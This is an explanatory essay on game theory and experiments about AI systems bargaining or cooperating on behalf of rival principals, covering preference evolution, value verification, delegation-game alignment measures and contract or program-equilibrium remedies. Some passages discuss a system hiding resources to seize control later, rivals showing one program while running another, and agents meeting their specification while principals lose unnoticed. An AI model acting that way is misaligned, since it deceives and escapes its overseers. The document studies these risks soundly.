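Even in the pricing example, each company is willing to compromise a little, but not as much as would be best for both. If both systems had equal weights, each company would earn 72. But if company 2's system has equal weights, company 1 can earn 74.9 by choosing α = 1/4, which leaves company 2 with 64.8.

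### Which preferences survive selection

In the aquifer game, one system's choice doesn't change what is best for the other, so a selfish weight does best among fixed weights. But selection might also act on other kinds of preferences, such as a reluctance to betray cooperators. In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) considered all possible preferences and found that only efficient outcomes are stable when players can observe each other's preferences.

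Suppose a few reluctant systems enter a population of selfish ones. They overpump when they meet a selfish system, so they do no worse than it does. When they meet each other, they can cooperate and get 3, which gives them an advantage. Biologists and economists call this a "secret handshake", because the newcomers behave like everyone else until they recognise their own kind.

If nobody can observe preferences, a system can't attract better treatment by being generous, so a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In the aquifer game, that means mutual overpumping.

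Between these two extremes, the reliability of the evidence can matter more than how often it is available. Suppose reluctant systems overpump unless an inspection proves to both that they are of the same kind. If inspections succeed only 5% of the time, two reluctant systems still average 1.1 when they meet and get 1 against selfish systems, which gives them a small advantage.

If players always receive a signal but it is wrong 49% of the time, a newcomer that cooperates whenever the signal is favourable will mostly meet selfish systems, and almost half of them will exploit it. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, proves that when signals are almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium (one in which any player who switched alone would do worse) remains stable however often players receive the signals. An occasional thorough inspection may therefore be more useful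 to AI developers than constant access to weak evidence.

Altruism and spite also lose some of their advantage if players can commit to a fixed action. In the grain market, if one system visibly commits to producing 15 units, a profit-maximising rival will produce only 7.5. The committed system's company then earns 112.5 and the rival's earns 56.25, even though the committed system's values haven't changed. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that when players can make such commitments, altruistic or spiteful preferences are no longer the only stable choice.

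They think these preferences can regain their advantage when players face many kinds of game. A fixed action is simple in one game, but a separate rule for every game becomes complicated, while one set of preferences can guide choices in all of them. This suggests that concern for others has a better chance in general-purpose assistants than in single-purpose systems such as pump controllers. Selection also works differently when individuals choose their partners, and *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that selfish preferences and efficient ones can each fail to prevail in that setting.

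### Whether an AI system can prove its values

A company that wants its rival to respond to its system's values has to convince the rival that the system holds them, but it often has a reason to lie about them. In the grain market, owner 1 would do best if manager 2 wrongly believed that manager 1 was rewarded for revenue. Manager 2 would then produce 8 units, and manager 1, who would really be maximising profit, would produce 11. Company 1 would earn 121, more than it could earn by actually changing manager 1's goals. Manager 2 therefore has good reason to doubt any announcement about those goals.

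Fershtman and Judd assume that managers learn each other's true incentives through repeated dealings, since contracts last a long time. DiGiovanni and colleagues also cite results in which players learn each other's preferences through repeated play, though they acknowledge that players may send deceptive signals. Such learning is less reliable with AI systems, because a principal can replace or retrain one at any time, and other players may learn little about the new system from the old one's record.

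A published specification is also weak evidence of how an AI will behave. It describes what the developer wants, but the training may not have worked, and the principal may have added private instructions. Even source code isn't proof if a rival can show one program and run another.

Some people who discuss bargaining between advanced AI systems think two systems could avoid this problem by merging. The systems would build a successor together, with each watching every step, give it a weighted sum of their utility functions, and then hand over their resources to it. Neither would need to trust the other's account of its own code, because both would have seen the successor being built. If they would otherwise have fought, they could share the resources the fight would have destroyed.

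Others doubt that this would work, because a neural network may not contain a utility function that anyone can separate from the rest of it. The successor could perhaps average the scores that the two networks give each outcome, but choosing fair weights would still require understanding what those scores meant. Each party would also have to check that the other had handed over everything, since a party with a hidden reserve could use it to seize control later.

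Private information also makes agreement harder. Suppose system 1 has found a weakness in system 2's defences and wants a larger share because of it. If system 1 proves this by revealing the weakness, system 2 can fix it. System 2 could promise a larger share in return for the proof, but system 1 would have to believe the promise. The political scientist James Fearon argued that private information and the difficulty of making binding commitments are the main reasons rational states fight when a bargain would be better for both. Merging would remove the commitment problem only after the parties had found a way to complete the merger.

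The prospect of a merger could also encourage an arms race. If the weights depend on how each party would do in a conflict, a party can improve its terms by acquiring weapons first. Supporters reply that the systems could predict the result of such a race and agree on weights without actually racing. But they would have to agree on the prediction, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength. So far, both supporters and critics are relying on arguments about idealised systems.

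### Exaggerating to get a better compromise

Even if the companies solve this problem, and each can verify that both systems maximise the same sum of utilities, somebody still has to find out what those utilities are. If the companies report their own, they may face another prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two companies' AI systems must choose one of three water plans or no plan. Each company values its favourite plan at 10, a shared plan at 7, the other company's favourite at 2 and no plan at 0. The systems add the values the two companies report for each option and choose the option with the highest total. Both companies must report values from 0 to 10, so neither can gain by using a larger scale.

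If both companies report honestly, the shared plan totals 14 and each favourite totals 12, so the shared plan wins and each company gets 7. If company 1 instead reports only 4 for the shared plan and 0 for company 2's favourite, the shared plan falls to 11 and company 2's favourite to 10, while company 1's favourite stays at 12 and wins. If both companies exaggerate this way, the favourites tie at 10 and the shared plan totals only 8. The systems then toss a coin between the favourites, which gives each company 6 on average.

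| | Company 2 is honest | Company 2 exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 is honest** | 7, 7 | 2, 10 |
| **Company 1 exaggerates** | 10, 2 | 6, 6 |

Exaggerating is the dominant strategy for each company, but both are worse off when both do it. Inspecting the systems wouldn't reveal the problem, because both would be maximising exactly the sum they were given.

The Nash bargaining solution has a similar weakness because it depends on what each party would get without a deal. Suppose two companies can share a gain of 10 and would each get nothing otherwise. If both report this honestly, each gets 5. If company 1 convincingly claims that it could get 4 elsewhere, it gets those 4 plus half of the remaining 6, for a total of 7. If both claim they could get 6 elsewhere, no division satisfies both claims, and they may lose the whole gain. Fershtman and Judd similarly point out that when managers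 split the gains from a deal, an owner can benefit by arranging for its manager to do well even if the negotiations fail, because the manager can then hold out for more.

Developers who train language models on human ratings can face the same problem. Suppose three people honestly rate a type of answer at 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, and the developer uses the average, 5. The third person can raise the average to 6 by reporting 9 instead. If the developer used the middle rating, this exaggeration would have no effect, because the middle rating would still be 5. But the middle rating ignores how strongly people feel, and two companies bargaining with each other have only two reports, so neither is in the middle.

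### Similar rivals and a common agent

Principals may also compete for influence over a single agent. For example, two large customers might press the same developer to favour them in its model's specification. Dutta, Levine and Modica (2018), in *Damned If You Do and Damned If You Don't*, find that greater similarity makes such customers compete harder, though one might expect it to make compromise easier.

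In the main model, each principal wants the agent to take a different action. Both commit effort to rewarding or punishing the agent based on imperfect signals of what it did. Principals are "similar" if they have similar amounts at stake or similar power to reward or punish the agent, so even two rivals who want exactly opposite things can be very similar.

Suppose success is worth 10 to one principal and 4 to the other, and both have the resources to compete. On average, the stronger principal gains 6 and the weaker gains nothing. If the weaker principal instead values success at 9, it still gains nothing, and the stronger principal's gain falls to 1. The weaker one can now threaten to spend more, so the stronger one has to spend more to stay ahead.

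The agent can suffer too. If the principals can punish it severely with little loss to themselves, it does better to join only the stronger one, or neither. Dutta and colleagues mention a Catholic Democrat whose church and party want votes for candidates on opposite sides of the abortion issue. A developer with two demanding customers could similarly decide to serve only one of them.

Whether the agent chooses a compromise that gives both principals part of what they want depends on whether the principals can recognise it. Suppose a principal sees signs of disobedience 10% of the time when the agent obeys, and 50% of the time when it serves the rival. The agent will compromise only if doing so produces such signs less than 30% of the time, the midpoint between the two, however valuable the compromise would be. A customer who tests only whether a model takes their side could therefore discourage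 the even-handed behaviour that both customers would prefer to a damaging contest. If an efficient compromise looks almost as good to each principal as full obedience, the agent nearly always chooses it.

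## What experiments with learning agents and language models show

Most of the results so far assume that an AI system has exactly the goal its principal specified and pursues it without mistakes, but real systems may do neither. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood therefore divide the principals' losses into those from control failures, where an agent doesn't act as its principal would want, and those from cooperation failures, where agents do badly together even though each follows its principal.

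### Two cars and two passengers

In Sourbut and colleagues' example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. The cars' goals differ from their passengers'. The first number in each pair is for car 1 or its passenger.

| Car 1 takes | Car 2 takes | Cars' utilities | Passengers' utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| motorway | motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| motorway | beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
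| beachfront | motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| beachfront | beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

The motorway is dominant for both cars, so both take it and the passengers get 2 and 3. If car 1 took the beachfront road instead, the passengers would get 4 and 6, the best result in the table for each of them. The passengers' interests don't conflict, and the loss comes entirely from their cars.

Solving only one of the two problems may not be enough. If the cars cooperated to maximise their own combined utility, they would take different roads, but they would have no reason to prefer the split that is best for the passengers to the one that gives each passenger 3. If each car instead had its passenger's utilities but the cars couldn't coordinate, both splits would be equilibria, because neither car could gain by switching roads alone.

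### Measuring alignment and capability

Sourbut and colleagues further divide both control and cooperation into alignment (what the agents' goals are) and capability (how well the agents pursue them), which gives four measures.

| Measure | Value of 0 | Value of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | agent's preferences are the opposite of its principal's | they are identical |
| Individual capability | agent makes its worst reply to the others | it makes its best reply |
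| Collective alignment | two equally strong agents have opposite preferences | all agents have identical preferences |
| Collective capability | agents do no better than their worst equilibrium | they reach their highest total |

Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the two utility functions, after both have been shifted to average zero across the outcomes and rescaled to the same size. With the distance measure that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, car 1 scores 0.24 and car 2 scores 0.90.

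Collective alignment compares each agent's utilities with the group's total. For two agents with equally strong preferences, the definition reduces to

1 − √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between their utilities across the outcomes. In the aquifer game, selfish systems score 0.11. The score reaches 0.29 at α = 1/4, where the dilemma disappears. But in the version of the service game with qualities from 0 to 100 and a bonus of 3, the agents score above 0.92 and still end up at quality 0. A high score therefore doesn't rule out a dilemma, and a low one doesn't imply it. Sourbut and colleagues prove that collective alignment can come arbitrarily close to 1 while the only equilibrium loses almost everything the principals could have had, even if every agent follows its principal perfectly.

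Their main theorem limits the principals' shortfall, which is the highest average utility they could have had minus what they get. With n principals, it is at most

(4K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

The first term is the loss from poor control. IAᵢ is the alignment between agent i and its principal, mᵢ is the strength of that principal's preferences, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. The second term is the loss from the agents' mistakes and poor cooperation. The agents could reach an average of w* by their own values. Their worst equilibrium gives them w₀, and their individual mistakes could lower this to wₑ. CC is their collective capability, and r converts the agents' units into the principals'. The remainder R is zero if the same conversion applies to every agent.

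If different agents need different conversions, even perfectly aligned and capable agents may fail to reach the highest total for the principals, because they may give some principals more weight than others.

A separate bound uses collective alignment to limit the gap between the best achievable average and the average if every player could have its favourite outcome at once. Greater alignment therefore raises the best achievable average, but it does not ensure that the agents reach it.

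Sourbut and colleagues tested these relationships on random games with about ten outcomes, varying one measure while keeping the others at 0.9. The principals did better as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than capability. The general pattern also held in games with up to a thousand outcomes. However, the researchers didn't have agents play the games. They calculated which outcomes fitted a given level of capability and averaged the principals' results, so the benefit of capability was largely built into the method. Averaging over random games would also hide the finely balanced ones in which partly shared values leave everyone worse off.

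### Simulated agents with a numerical weight

Few experiments set the weight on the other party as a number and vary it. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent predicts its partner's next move and chooses somewhat randomly, favoring the action with the higher weighted payoff. The weight works exactly like α. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the version of the aquifer game with more to gain by overpumping alone.

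When both agents had the same weight, mutual cooperation was rare at low weights. It rose above half of all rounds near a weight of 0.40 and exceeded 80% by 0.50. The greed threshold for these payoffs is 0.40, so the agents changed their behaviour at about the weight that the single-round calculation predicts.

In another test, one agent's weight stayed at 0.5. When the other's increased from 0.20 to 0.25, mutual cooperation rose from 49% to 72% of rounds. The agents assumed that a partner would maximise its own payoff, so they expected defection even from a partner that cared about them. The fear threshold, here 1/5, is the one that matters against an expected defector.

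Unequal weights led to exploitation. When one agent had a weight of 0.6 and the other had none, the first cooperated and got 0 per round, while the second defected and got 5. Two selfish agents would have got 1 each. Better predictions didn't protect the caring agent, because its weight was fixed. They didn't make selfish agents cooperate either, but planning several rounds ahead did help when the partner played tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move).

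These results support the theory about when concern for the other party removes a dilemma and what happens when only one party has that concern. But in this game, as in the standard aquifer game, partly shared values can't leave both parties worse off than they would be with no shared values.

### Sixteen learners with different morals

Researchers have been adding prosocial rewards to learning agents since at least 2018. In 2020, McKee and colleagues found that groups of only altruists collected more in total but divided it less equally. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi mixed agents with nine kinds of reward, using the standard aquifer payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

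A selfish agent learned from its own payoff, and a utilitarian agent learned from the sum of both players' payoffs, equivalent to α = 1/2. Of three other prosocial types, one was rewarded for equal payoffs, one was rewarded for cooperating, and one was penalised for defecting against a partner whose last move was to cooperate. The remaining four types had the opposite aims to the four prosocial types. Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each other type. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' last moves, chose a partner and played one round.

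Cooperation was highest, at around 70%, when most agents were utilitarians or were rewarded for cooperating. In the mostly utilitarian population, ten of the sixteen agents had rewards that clearly favoured cooperation, so much of its high rate reflects its makeup. The selfish agent there cooperated only about 10% of the time in the second half of training. Selfish agents cooperated most, at nearly 40%, among agents rewarded for equal payoffs. Those agents were rewarded as much for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation, and the two outcomes were equally common in their population.

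The agents that followed the rule against betraying cooperators earned the lowest material payoffs. They learned to choose habitual defectors as partners, because they couldn't break the rule with someone who hadn't cooperated. They then cooperated, and the defectors exploited them. Their own reward stayed high throughout, so someone who monitored only how well they met their specification would have seen nothing wrong, even while a principal who cared about the payoffs was losing heavily.

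More generally, prosocial agents earned less than selfish and antisocial ones. Agents counted the other player's payoff either fully or not at all, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if they had given it partial weight.

### Training a language model on moral rewards

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), the same researchers, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, also trained a language model in this way. They used Gemma2-2b-it, a 2024 Google model with about two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. To make it harder for the model to repeat text about the prisoner's dilemma from its training data, they didn't name the game in the prompt and called the choices "action1" and "action2", though they did state the payoffs.

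The model played either tit-for-tat or another copy that was also learning. Against tit-for-tat, it learned the following behaviour:

| Reward during training | Behaviour learned |
|---|---|
| own payoff | defected |
| penalty for defecting after the other cooperated | almost never broke the rule, and mostly cooperated |
| sum of both payoffs | cooperated |
| own payoff plus the penalty | cooperated about half the time, but avoided breaking the rule |

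The selfish version could have earned 3 a round by cooperating steadily with tit-for-tat, but it earned only 1. When two copies learned together, those with the summed or combined reward defected slightly more. Training a selfish version further on either moral reward largely reversed its behaviour.

The researchers then tested the trained models on four other games. The model trained on the sum of payoffs cooperated almost every time, even in games where the highest total required defection, so it had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total. Its behaviour changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of the two action labels from training, which suggests that it had partly learned to choose a particular label regardless of its meaning.

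This is a control failure in Sourbut and colleagues' sense. A developer might reward a model for an equal-weight compromise, see the right behaviour in every training game, and still produce a model that doesn't have that compromise as its goal. Larger models may generalise better, but we can't tell from this experiment.

### Telling models how much to care

Other researchers leave the model unchanged and describe its values in the prompt. Many use social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people weigh their own payoffs against other people's. It is an angle, where 0 degrees means giving no weight to the other person's payoff and 45 degrees means weighing both payoffs roughly equally.

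In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 56 profiles taken from human participants. The models then made choices in the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass while a shared pot grows. If player A stops immediately, A gets 30 and B gets 10. If nobody stops before the fifth turn, A can take 150 and leave B with 50. A selfish player who reasons backwards from the last turn would stop at once.

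The higher the angle in the prompt, the less likely the models were to stop, except on the final turn of a version in which passing left both players with nothing. Stopping was better for both players there, and more prosocial profiles made it slightly more likely. The models therefore responded to the effects of their choices and didn't simply treat "pass" as the kind action.

Without a profile, the models behaved very differently from one another. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, always passed in a version that ended with an equal split, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, stopped from the third turn onwards. Three models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, scored below 23% on a test of the rules. With profiles, GPT-5.4 Mini still came closest to the human results in the equal-split version, so choices that look suitably prosocial may not reflect an understanding of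 the game. Saponara and colleagues had to turn off the models' step-by-step reasoning to measure the probability of each choice. The models answered one turn at a time and never played each other, so the results show how a single system responds to a stated weight, but not what two such systems would do together.

Some studies do have the models interact. In *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025), agents that promised each other resources ended with an average of 343 units if the prompt made them prosocial and 300 if it made them self-interested. The self-interested agents more often delivered less than they had promised. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) had five players with angles of −15, 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees play Port of Mars together, a game in which settlers must maintain a shared habitat while pursuing their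 own projects. In trades, the less prosocial players more often asked for more than they offered. But the study also suggests that models may have a prosocial default that the prompt can't fully override.

If so, the number in a prompt isn't the model's actual weight. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) also found that agents in a social dilemma fell into two types, and that the split persisted across different versions of the prompt.

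### Mixing instructions in groups of up to 256

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, small models from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model wrote strategies for a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude, first in words and then in code. The programs then played 20 rounds in groups of 4 to 256, with every possible mixture of the two attitudes.

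In a public goods game, the organiser doubled all contributions and divided them equally. In a collective risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In a common pool game, the players harvested a resource that regrew. The next table shows how often each model's strategies cooperated when the researchers ran them against every possible history of the other players' moves in a short four-player game.

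| Model | Attitude | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| | Selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| | Selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| | Selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |

The instructions clearly affected behaviour, but the same instruction affected different models very differently. Two principals who put the same agreed sentence in their systems' prompts could therefore still end up with different compromises.

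In the public goods game, results for Claude and GPT collapsed when the share of Collective strategies fell to around 40%. Many of these strategies cooperated only if enough others had done so in the previous round. Gemini's groups did fairly well even when every strategy was Selfish. But in the common pool game, a group of 64 Gemini strategies achieved only half the possible gain even when all were Collective.

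In the collective risk game, more concern for the group wasn't always better. Groups did best when about half of the strategies were Collective, and beyond that they contributed more than they needed to. A player keeps 1 by not contributing, and everyone gets 2 if the group reaches the target. In a group of 64, the average payoff is 2.5 if exactly half contribute and 2 if everyone does.

With the same payoffs, some concern for others can be worse than none. If 31 of the 64 contribute, they just miss the target. Each contributor then gets nothing, instead of the 1 it would have got if nobody had contributed, and the other 33 get 1 either way. A group of altruists slightly too small to reach the target would therefore hurt its own principals and help nobody.

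Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. The next table shows where these populations settled. Welfare ranges from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
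| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In large groups, most users switched to selfish agents. For the collective risk game, 23% is roughly the result if nobody ever contributes. This agrees with the argument that principals have little reason to adopt compromise values on their own. Some groups of four consisted entirely of Collective agents, and their success encouraged other users to copy them. The exact results depended on how strongly users responded to differences in payoff. The agents couldn't communicate or identify each other, which makes cooperation harder than it would be for two companies that know each other well.

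### Altruists that starve

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) left the payoffs out of the prompts, because stating them may lead a model to repeat a familiar answer instead of working out what to do. Their agents fished in a shared lake and had to learn from the results. They could also punish each other and vote on a group rule. Each agent began with either an altruistic norm, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible. The groups were all altruistic, all selfish or evenly split. A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the lake was exhausted or an agent starved.

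When fish grew back slowly, groups of larger models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, lasted longer if they began with altruistic norms. Smaller models exhausted the lake early whatever their starting norm. When fish grew back quickly, smaller models often lasted longer if they began with selfish norms, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little to survive.

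Of the language-model experiments, this one comes closest to showing that agents who care about others can do worse than agents who don't. But the altruists failed because they misjudged how much they could safely catch, not because their values gave them a reason to act against each other. The effect was also small. In the lake with fast regrowth, the mixture of starting norms explained about 2% of the variation in survival time, while the choice of model explained 28%. Gupta and colleagues ran only ten trials for each combination.

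### What a direct test would need

No known experiment gives interacting AI systems a range of partial weights and checks whether all their principals do worse than they would with selfish systems. Most language model studies compare two broad instructions, in games where more concern for others usually helps. Many also state the payoffs of well-known games, and hiding a game's name helps only a little because a model may still recognise the payoffs.

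The three-option canal game would make a better test, because both companies should do worse at α = 0.25 than with selfish systems. Since the game is unfamiliar, a model would be less likely to have memorised the answer. Researchers could also disguise it as an ordinary business decision and change the numbers between trials.

Researchers would first need to check that each system had the intended weight, which they could measure with a series of keep-or-give choices. A system with α = 0.25 should keep 1 unit for its principal rather than give the other principal 2.5, but it should give up that unit if the other principal would get 3.5. If the systems passed this check and both companies still did worse than with selfish systems, the loss would be a failure of cooperation. If the systems failed, the experiment would mainly be testing whether a developer can give a system a compromise goal.

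## Ways to specify values or agreements that avoid the dilemma

Putting weight on other principals' utilities is one way to get AI systems to cooperate. Principals can also give every system exactly the same goal. Or they can leave each system loyal to its own principal and change the agreements between the systems, what the systems know about each other, or how many systems a user can choose from.

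| Remedy | What the principals specify | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common objective | the same weighted sum for every system | agreement on the weights | one mistake affects every system |
| Binding deals | separate values and an enforceable agreement | a way to enforce it | the parties can't agree, or use the same powers to make threats |
| Conditional programs | separate values and a rule for responding to the other system | reliable information about that system | the information is false or irrelevant |
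| Competition | separate values for each provider's system | a user whose values lie within the range the systems span | all the systems share a bias |

### One objective for every system

Suppose both charitable funds' systems maximise the sum of the two funds' utilities. A dollar of climate work then counts as 4, because it is worth 2 to each fund, and a dollar of street cleaning counts as 3. So both systems give to climate work, and each fund gets 40 instead of 30.

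Somebody has to choose the weights, though, and the parties may never agree on them. In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) doubt that people's values will converge, even with the help of very capable AI advisers. People with different values agree on goods such as health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once people have enough of them. Even two people who both want as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences are happiest.

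A common objective also gives every system the same mistakes. Suppose the climate charity wastes half its money, so a dollar given to it is worth only 1 to each fund, but the shared specification still sets its value at 2. Both systems give the charity everything, and each fund gets 20 instead of the 30 it would have got from clean streets. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of making this mistake, all ten would make it in one case out of ten billion. If they shared one specification with the same 10% chance of error, all ten systems would be wrong in one case out of ten. The average number of faulty systems is the same, but a shared specification may leave no sound system to reveal the fault.

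The parties also lose systems that put their own interests first. Suppose the climate charity closes, and a dollar spent on streets is worth 3.1 to fund 1 in Town 1 but still 3 to fund 2 in Town 2. Two systems that maximise the total value to both funds will spend all $20,000 in Town 1. Fund 1 gets 62,000 and fund 2 gets nothing, even though one of the systems belongs to fund 2.

### Binding deals between loyal systems

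A deal doesn't require either party to care about the other. Tomasik argues that compromise is worthwhile even with people whose goals leave you indifferent or uneasy, and mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's 2008 proposal that charities for and against gun control cancel part of their spending and give the money to a cause both support, such as aid to poor countries. If each side cancelled $1 million of equally effective campaigning, neither would lose ground. Such deals are rare, Tomasik suggests, partly because each side thinks its own campaign is more effective, or doesn't want to admit that its own is less effective.

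The two charitable funds could make a matching pledge. Each can sign a binding promise to give its $10,000 to climate work if the other fund signs too. Otherwise it gives locally. In thousands, the results are:

| | Fund 2 signs | Fund 2 doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund 1 signs** | 40, 40 | 30, 30 |
| **Fund 1 doesn't sign** | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |

Signing never leaves a fund worse off here, and a fund that signs gains 10 if the other fund signs too. An unconditional promise would be risky, because a fund would get only 20 if it gave to climate work and the other fund did not.

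One fund can solve the problem by itself if it commits first. Suppose fund 1 promises to give m dollars to climate work for every dollar fund 2 gives. When fund 2 moves a dollar from streets to climate work, it loses 3 and gains 2(1 + m), so it will do so if m is above 1/2. At m = 0.6, fund 2 gives $10,000, and fund 1 gives $6,000 and spends its other $4,000 on streets. Fund 1 gets 44 and fund 2 gets 32. Both gain, but each would rather set the rate. If both promise a 60% match and wait for the other to give, neither gives anything to climate work and each is back at 30.

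Contracts can attach payments to actions. Suppose the two farming companies agree that each must pay the other 1.5 if it overpumps. Overpumping while the other cooperates then yields 2.5 instead of 4, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating while the other overpumps yields 1.5, more than the 1 from both overpumping. Cooperation is therefore dominant even for selfish systems, so neither company has to pay.

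*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts and other arrangements with language models told to maximise their own points. The models proposed and voted on contracts. They also proposed mediators, which act for any player that delegates its choice to them. A mediator might cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise, much like the matching pledge. The next table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved across four social dilemmas, first with all models equally common and then after a simulation in which users switched to better-scoring models.

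| Arrangement | Models equally common | After users switched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Information about others' past behaviour | 23–32% | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

When agents competed for users, cooperation became almost universal if they had a mediator, a contract or repeated play, and rarer if they had none of these. Earlier simulations that let users choose between "Collective" and "Selfish" agents mostly ended with selfish ones. Prosocial instructions help a user's rivals, but a good contract makes cooperation benefit the user who wants it.

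Even so, an arrangement doesn't guarantee cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues point out that everyone rejecting the contract and defecting is still an equilibrium. They also cite a proof by Jackson and Wilkie (2005) that players can't achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by each promising payments separately. Later schemes therefore require players to accept a contract before it takes effect, or to make their promises in small steps.

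States have no court that could reliably enforce such a contract. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss disarmament as an alternative. The parties take turns giving up options and verify each step before taking the next. For example, the farming companies might dismantle their pumps one at a time. Every step has to leave both sides with a reason to continue, which isn't always possible.

### What parties can gain from trading, and what threats can take away

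MacAskill and Moorhouse see large potential gains from trade between people with different moral views. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a pleasant society in our galaxy, while a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible everywhere. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get almost everything they want. Groups can also share the same resources. If one values bliss and another values wisdom, they might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

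Parties with similar values can have less to trade. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but of different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie and Bob have more similar values, but each may gain more from a deal with Claudia, because no act of worship satisfies both Annie and Bob. Gains from trade are also likely to be small if each party always wants more resources and has its own very specific use for them.

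Parties that can make binding deals can also make binding threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. If bad outcomes matter more than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could outweigh the gains from trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that all parties would accept a legal system that prevented such threats. Trade also does little for views that nobody with power holds, or for a minority if the majority can ban what the minority values.

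### Programs that read each other's code

A system can make its cooperation conditional if it can find out how the other system will respond. Suppose each farming company submits a program to play the aquifer game, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both companies submit this program, each gets 3. A company that submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

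This works even though both companies are selfish, but it is fragile, because a single extra space in one program would make both defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the charitable funds' programs might differ for good reason, since each would contain code about its own causes.

Oesterheld proposed a sturdier program in 2019. It cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs play each other, they start a chain of nested simulations. Each level has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating, and every level above then copies that choice. With ε = 1%, the chain has 100 levels on average and always ends in cooperation.

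A program that always overpumps gains little by exploiting this one. It gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε. At ε = 1%, that is 1.03, compared with 3 from cooperating. Cooperation remains a best choice for any ε up to 2/3.

The simulating program is less fragile because it responds to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that it also cooperates with programs that search for a mathematical proof, for instance that the other program will cooperate with them. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, allows two such programs to prove each other's cooperation without circular reasoning. The copy test fails to produce cooperation with any of these programs.

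One of the proof-based programs is stricter than the rest because it also checks that the other program would punish a constant defector. If it requires punishment at least 99% of the time and the simulating program has ε = 5%, the proof-based program will defect. Two developers who both want robust cooperation may therefore still need to agree on details like these.

Reading code is harder with real AI systems than in these examples. A neural network would have to take in another network at least as large as itself, but most networks accept inputs far smaller than themselves. The code shown must also be the code that actually runs, as with any inspection of values.

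### Cooperation based on similarity

Systems may be able to cooperate without seeing each other's code if they have a trustworthy measure of how similar they are. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), study programs that see only a single number measuring how different they are. Each company chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the number is no higher than the threshold. In their main example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

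With the standard aquifer payoffs, both companies choosing a threshold of 1 is an equilibrium in which their programs always cooperate. Suppose company 1 tries to cheat by lowering its threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so its program defects when the error is above 0.8, which happens 20% of the time. But the larger gap also makes company 2's program defect 10% of the time. Company 1 gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from company 2's, so its average falls from 3 to 2.9.

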